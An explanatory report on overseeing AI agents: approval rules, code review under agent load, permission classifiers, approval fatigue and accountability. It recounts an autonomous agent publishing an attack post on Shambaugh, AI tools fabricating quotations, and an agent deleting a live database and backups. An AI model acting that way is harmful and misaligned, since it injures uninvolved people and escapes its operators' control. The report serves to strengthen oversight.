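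In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its post. He could not tell whether a person had told the agent to write the attack. According to another of his posts, copied on Longterm Wiki, the agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment. The operator had put the agent on an isolated machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why.

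The attack came from a single agent that could publish without review, so it does not show how well agents review each other. The next case involved a person using AI tools. On 13 February the news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack, with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI agents, and he suspects that a tool could not open the page and generated plausible quotations instead.

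Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) confirms that an AI tool generated the quotations and calls publishing them "a serious failure of our standards". The OECD incident database entry *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) identifies the tools as ChatGPT and an experimental program based on Claude Code. A fact-checking agent could have searched the blog for the quoted words, provided it treated a blocked page as a reason to stop. Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026) lists a similar error at The New York Times, which published an AI summary of Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a direct quotation.

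The Washington Post's personalised podcasts come closer to a team of agents. *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (Chappell, 2025) reports that one model turns an article into a script and a second checks the script for accuracy. *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025) reports that between 68% and 84% of scripts failed in three rounds of internal tests. The company had told its testers to fail a script when in doubt, so many of the faults may have been minor, but staff described invented and misattributed quotations.

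The company has not published how many errors the second model caught, so the value of using that model is unknown. The human testers found the problem and concluded in their review that small changes to the prompts were unlikely to help much. The product team recommended releasing the podcasts anyway, with a label warning of possible errors.

### Controls before publication

The simplest protection is to let agents produce only drafts. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) describes four Norwegian newsrooms whose guidelines require a person to approve AI-generated content before publication and require clear labels on any exceptions. The password-reset company can enforce this rule as it does for code, with a publisher that rejects any version without a recorded approval.

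A named editor with time to check the work should give the approval. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes a plan to have a chatbot turn reporters' material into articles and a newly hired specialist check the facts. By contrast, *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) describes one person producing more than 50 stories a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes for each story, including the writing.

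A limit on posting should therefore depend on how much the editor can check. The publisher can also email 500 customers first and wait an hour for complaints before emailing the rest, as in a staged release of code. Agents should post only through accounts that the company controls and that carry its name, because Shambaugh had no way to find out who was responsible for MJ Rathbun.

Claims about real people need extra checks, because a false one can harm someone with no connection to the company. An ordinary program can compare each quotation with the original, word for word, and block the text if it finds a difference or cannot open the source. This would catch invented words but not a genuine remark taken out of context. A person should also read any accusation and give the accused a chance to reply before publication.

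### Disclosure and corrections

Telling readers how a text was made does not make the text accurate. The Washington Post's app advises listeners to "verify information" against the original articles, which leaves the fact-checking to them. The paper's staff union objected, asking why the Post, which corrects errors in its stories, would support technology held to a lower standard.

A correction has to say what was wrong, because readers may still find copies of a deleted article. Ars Technica removed its article on the day it appeared, but the link led to an error page until the editor's note replaced it on Sunday, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*. Shambaugh had already linked to an archived copy so that readers could see the false quotations.

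After the rollback, the password-reset company should email everyone who received the announcement, say that the feature is not yet available, and explain how to get help in the meantime. It also has to correct the help page and any support replies that repeated the claim. To do this, it needs a record of which version each customer received. The record matters even more for personalised podcasts, because two listeners may have heard different mistakes.

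## Which decisions still go to a person

A named editor can approve every announcement because the password-reset company sends only a few. Its coding agents may propose dozens of changes a day, so the company has to choose which changes a person will examine.

### More changes than people can read

Code review used to keep pace with little planning because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that this is no longer true, since an agent can write a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph. Wang reports that changes to Anthropic's monorepo, a repository shared by many projects, rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September.

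Meta has a similar problem. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over a year the amount of code in each change grew by 105.9% and the number of changes per developer by 51%. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now submits about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

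LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. In the survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written (Kerner, 2026). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies worry about review. But Meta's figures, which come from its own records, are consistent with the survey's findings.

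The 47% may still use human review. In the same survey, 82% said developers manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understood the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

Other steps besides reading are also under strain. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* cites CircleCI's analysis of 28 million CI workflows, which found that total activity rose 59%, but activity on the main branch, the shared version of the code, fell 7% for the median team. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years, so some of the extra code was failing before a reviewer could approve it.

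### Approval by risk

A team that can't read every change can have people review the ones that could do the most damage. The Claude Code team runs automated checks on every pull request, and a program that classifies changes by risk decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. paddo reports that changes to billing, the auto-updater and the CI files always need a person's approval, and that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The auto-updater installs new versions on users' computers, and an agent that could edit the CI files without a person's approval could weaken the checks on every later change.

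In March, Anthropic said its reviewing agents would not approve pull requests because that was "still a human call". The Claude Code team now wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author.

The team tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments people write, and how long a pull request waits for a person. For approvals, it tracks both the median and the 95th percentile, the level that only one pull request in twenty exceeds. The median alone could mislead, because it would be zero if 90 of 100 pull requests needed no approvals and the other ten needed four each.

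A team could improve all these measures by reviewing nothing, so the Claude Code team uses the rates of reverts and incidents as a guardrail. If they rise, people are spending the time they saved on repairs. Suppose a company skips a ten-minute review on each of 200 changes, which saves about 33 hours. If four extra faults get through and each takes two engineers an eight-hour day to fix, the repairs take 64 hours. However, the rates rise only after somebody notices a fault, and they do not measure whether engineers still understand the code.

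Meta's RADAR system judges the risk of code changes using fixed rules, a statistical risk score, a language-model reviewer and automatic tests. A change that fails any of these goes to a person. RADAR excludes open-source code and code subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. An agent's routine job, such as removing unused code, must also have had no production incidents in the past 60 days and few reverts. Approved changes still wait for a set time so that a person can reject them.

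Adams and colleagues give an example of a risk-score setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would be more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, so the score is a good guide to which changes people should review. But the other 40% of changes that cause incidents would not be flagged.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The revert rate for the changes it reviewed was a third of the rate for other changes, and the incident rate was a fiftieth. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison does not measure RADAR's causal effect. RADAR selects changes that look safe, so these would probably cause less trouble whoever reviewed them. Meta could test the system more fairly by randomly sending some eligible changes to a person.

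The password-reset company could use rules like these:

| Change or action | Who approves it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake on the help page | Nobody | It is harmless and easy to undo |
| Shorten the reset link's time limit | The owner | Tests cannot decide between security and convenience |
| Change how the site creates or checks reset links | Two engineers, one with security experience | A fault could let a thief take over accounts |
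| Change the CI files or these approval rules | An engineer who did not request the change | It could weaken every later check |
| Email all customers | The named editor | Nobody can recall the email |
| Delete customer records | The owner and an engineer | Recovery may be impossible |
| Switch off a faulty reset page | Nobody, but the agent alerts the engineer on duty | Thieves could take over more accounts while the agent waits |

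Software should choose the row based on the files and systems that a change affects, rather than on the agent's own description of the change, which may be mistaken or influenced by an attacker. A pull request that fits several rows needs the strictest approval among them.

### Approving without looking

Rules like these help only if people examine the requests that reach them. People who see too many requests tend to accept them without reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This does not prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless.

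Partway through a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers in an Anthropic experiment saw one request that described a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, a classifier that approves or blocks actions automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

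Human review added little to the classifier's checks. People blocked only six of the 116 commands the classifier let through, compared with about 16 expected if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Having people check every command as well would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product that contains this classifier. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than developers at work. This makes the study stronger evidence that attention falls during a session than evidence of how often developers miss danger in their own work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

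Reviewers of pull requests can also approve too quickly. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) analyses 77,949 merged pull requests from 261 repositories. About 62% of approvals contained no words, and 509 arrived faster than anyone could have read the change. A silent approval can follow careful reading, but reviewers also gave changes of more than 1,000 lines about a quarter of the attention per line that they gave mid-sized ones. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes people on code changes, so it has a commercial interest in these findings.

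One remedy is to ask people less often. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises teams whose agents keep asking about mundane actions to adjust the limits on what agents can do without asking. For example, a team could let an agent write to a scratch folder. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer built a prototype that automatically approved routine actions 90% of the time and sent sensitive ones to a person, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Too many requests can also lead people to turn the checks off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. But asking less often is not enough, since testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session.

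A request for approval should also say plainly what the action will do. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Part of the difference may be that plans give people more to disagree with, but plans are also easier to understand than commands. At PocketOS, a request that read "Delete the live customer database and its backups" would have given a person a much better reason to stop than one that identified a disk by its ID.

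Attached evidence gives the reviewer something to check. In Huang and colleagues' fact-checking tests, experts who saw an agent's evidence corrected many more mistakes than they introduced. For the password reset, the coder could attach a test log showing that a link fails on its second use, and point to the lines of code that enforce the rule. These pointers are important because 68% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

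A company should also check whether its human reviewers are paying attention. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, recommends monitoring how often people override agents and how quickly they respond. If a reviewer approves 600 lines in ten seconds, the company should probably give that person less to review.

### Should people still read the code?

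*My Robot Army* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a workflow in which Bronsdon defines the task and its limits, and agents write the code, test it and review it with models from different companies. A lead agent checks their evidence and brings Bronsdon only the decisions that need human judgement. Bronsdon makes an exception for code whose failure could endanger lives or critical infrastructure.

The best evidence for this view is that the Claude Code team merged far more changes while reverting a smaller share of them. The review that agents are replacing was also often superficial. Only 16% of Anthropic's pull requests received substantive comments before it introduced its reviewing agents, compared with 54% by March.

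Other models can also find faults without a person reading the code. In five weeks of paddo's work, models from other companies made 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. Claude then confirmed at least one bug reported in 45 of them, and a serious one in 29. The counts are rough, because some code changed between the two reviews and one pull request accounted for 12 of the 29. They are also evidence that a model's review can miss bugs, since Claude's first review had probably missed many of these.

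Opponents worry that people will lose their shared understanding of a system when they stop reading code. Osmani notes that engineers used to learn how a system fitted together by reading each other's changes, and Wang's account lists this shared understanding as one of code review's two purposes. InfoQ reports that the Claude Code team now says nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code. In LeadDev's survey, only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the wider system.

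This matters most when the agents can't fix a problem. Suppose the reset page starts locking customers out at night and the coder's repairs keep failing. An engineer who has never read the code must learn how it works before doing anything useful. IMDA also warns that people can lose their professional skills and that this can threaten business continuity. These concerns are reasonable, but neither the survey answers nor the revert rates measure how much slower a team becomes at handling an emergency.

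*Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026) reports complaints about colleagues who accept an agent's work without thinking and leave reviewers to take responsibility for it, but asks how much of this is just frustration. Cate also points out that most teams are not starting from scratch, and that people and agents work on the same code, much as self-driving cars share roads with human drivers. Cate therefore explored an automatic gate that a change would have to pass before anyone was asked to review it.

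The two sides agree that some code still needs a person. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* recommends experts for legal risk and security-sensitive code, and product managers and designers for questions of taste. It is harder to say whether a person can judge a change's purpose and risk from evidence alone. The password-reset company's owner can choose a thirty-minute limit without seeing any code. But a test log will show that a link works twice only if somebody thought to try it twice. So it makes sense for an engineer to read the code that creates and checks the links, even if nobody reads the code for the page's layout.

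### Who is answerable

LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it. A company should decide who is accountable before something breaks.

The Claude Code team's rule is "You land it, you own it". Whoever merges a change is responsible for it, even if agents wrote and reviewed every line. After release, the author and the engineer on call watch for problems. The rule gives people a reason to ask for evidence before they merge, but it is unfair to someone who has had no time to examine that evidence. A change that merges without anyone's approval also needs a named owner, such as the engineer who gave the agent the task.

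Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review, but that the company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, a person reviews that engineer's changes until their record improves.

The person who merges a change may not control everything that could go wrong with it. Amazon blamed its December interruption on a role with the wrong access, and the person who sets up a role may not be the person who starts the agent. The password-reset company could make one engineer responsible for the code, the editor for the announcement, and another person for the agents' permissions and approval rules. Customers should still be able to hold the company responsible for all of it.

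Government guidance also calls for human accountability. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* tells departments to consider agents only when accountability is clearly defined and assigned. An Australian Government standard requires agencies to assign human accountability for decisions that result from agents' work.

Guidance varies on how much people should approve. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its partners advised requiring human approval "where the cost of error is high", such as when deleting critical records, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In August, ASD (2026) recommended having a person review, approve and monitor agents' actions.

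IMDA recognises that it is impractical for people to continuously oversee every agent's work at scale. It describes four levels of involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who observes and may audit the work afterwards. It recommends requiring human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly auditing whether that oversight still works. Testers rejected only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 requests, so a few well-chosen checkpoints are likely to protect a company better than asking a person to approve everything.
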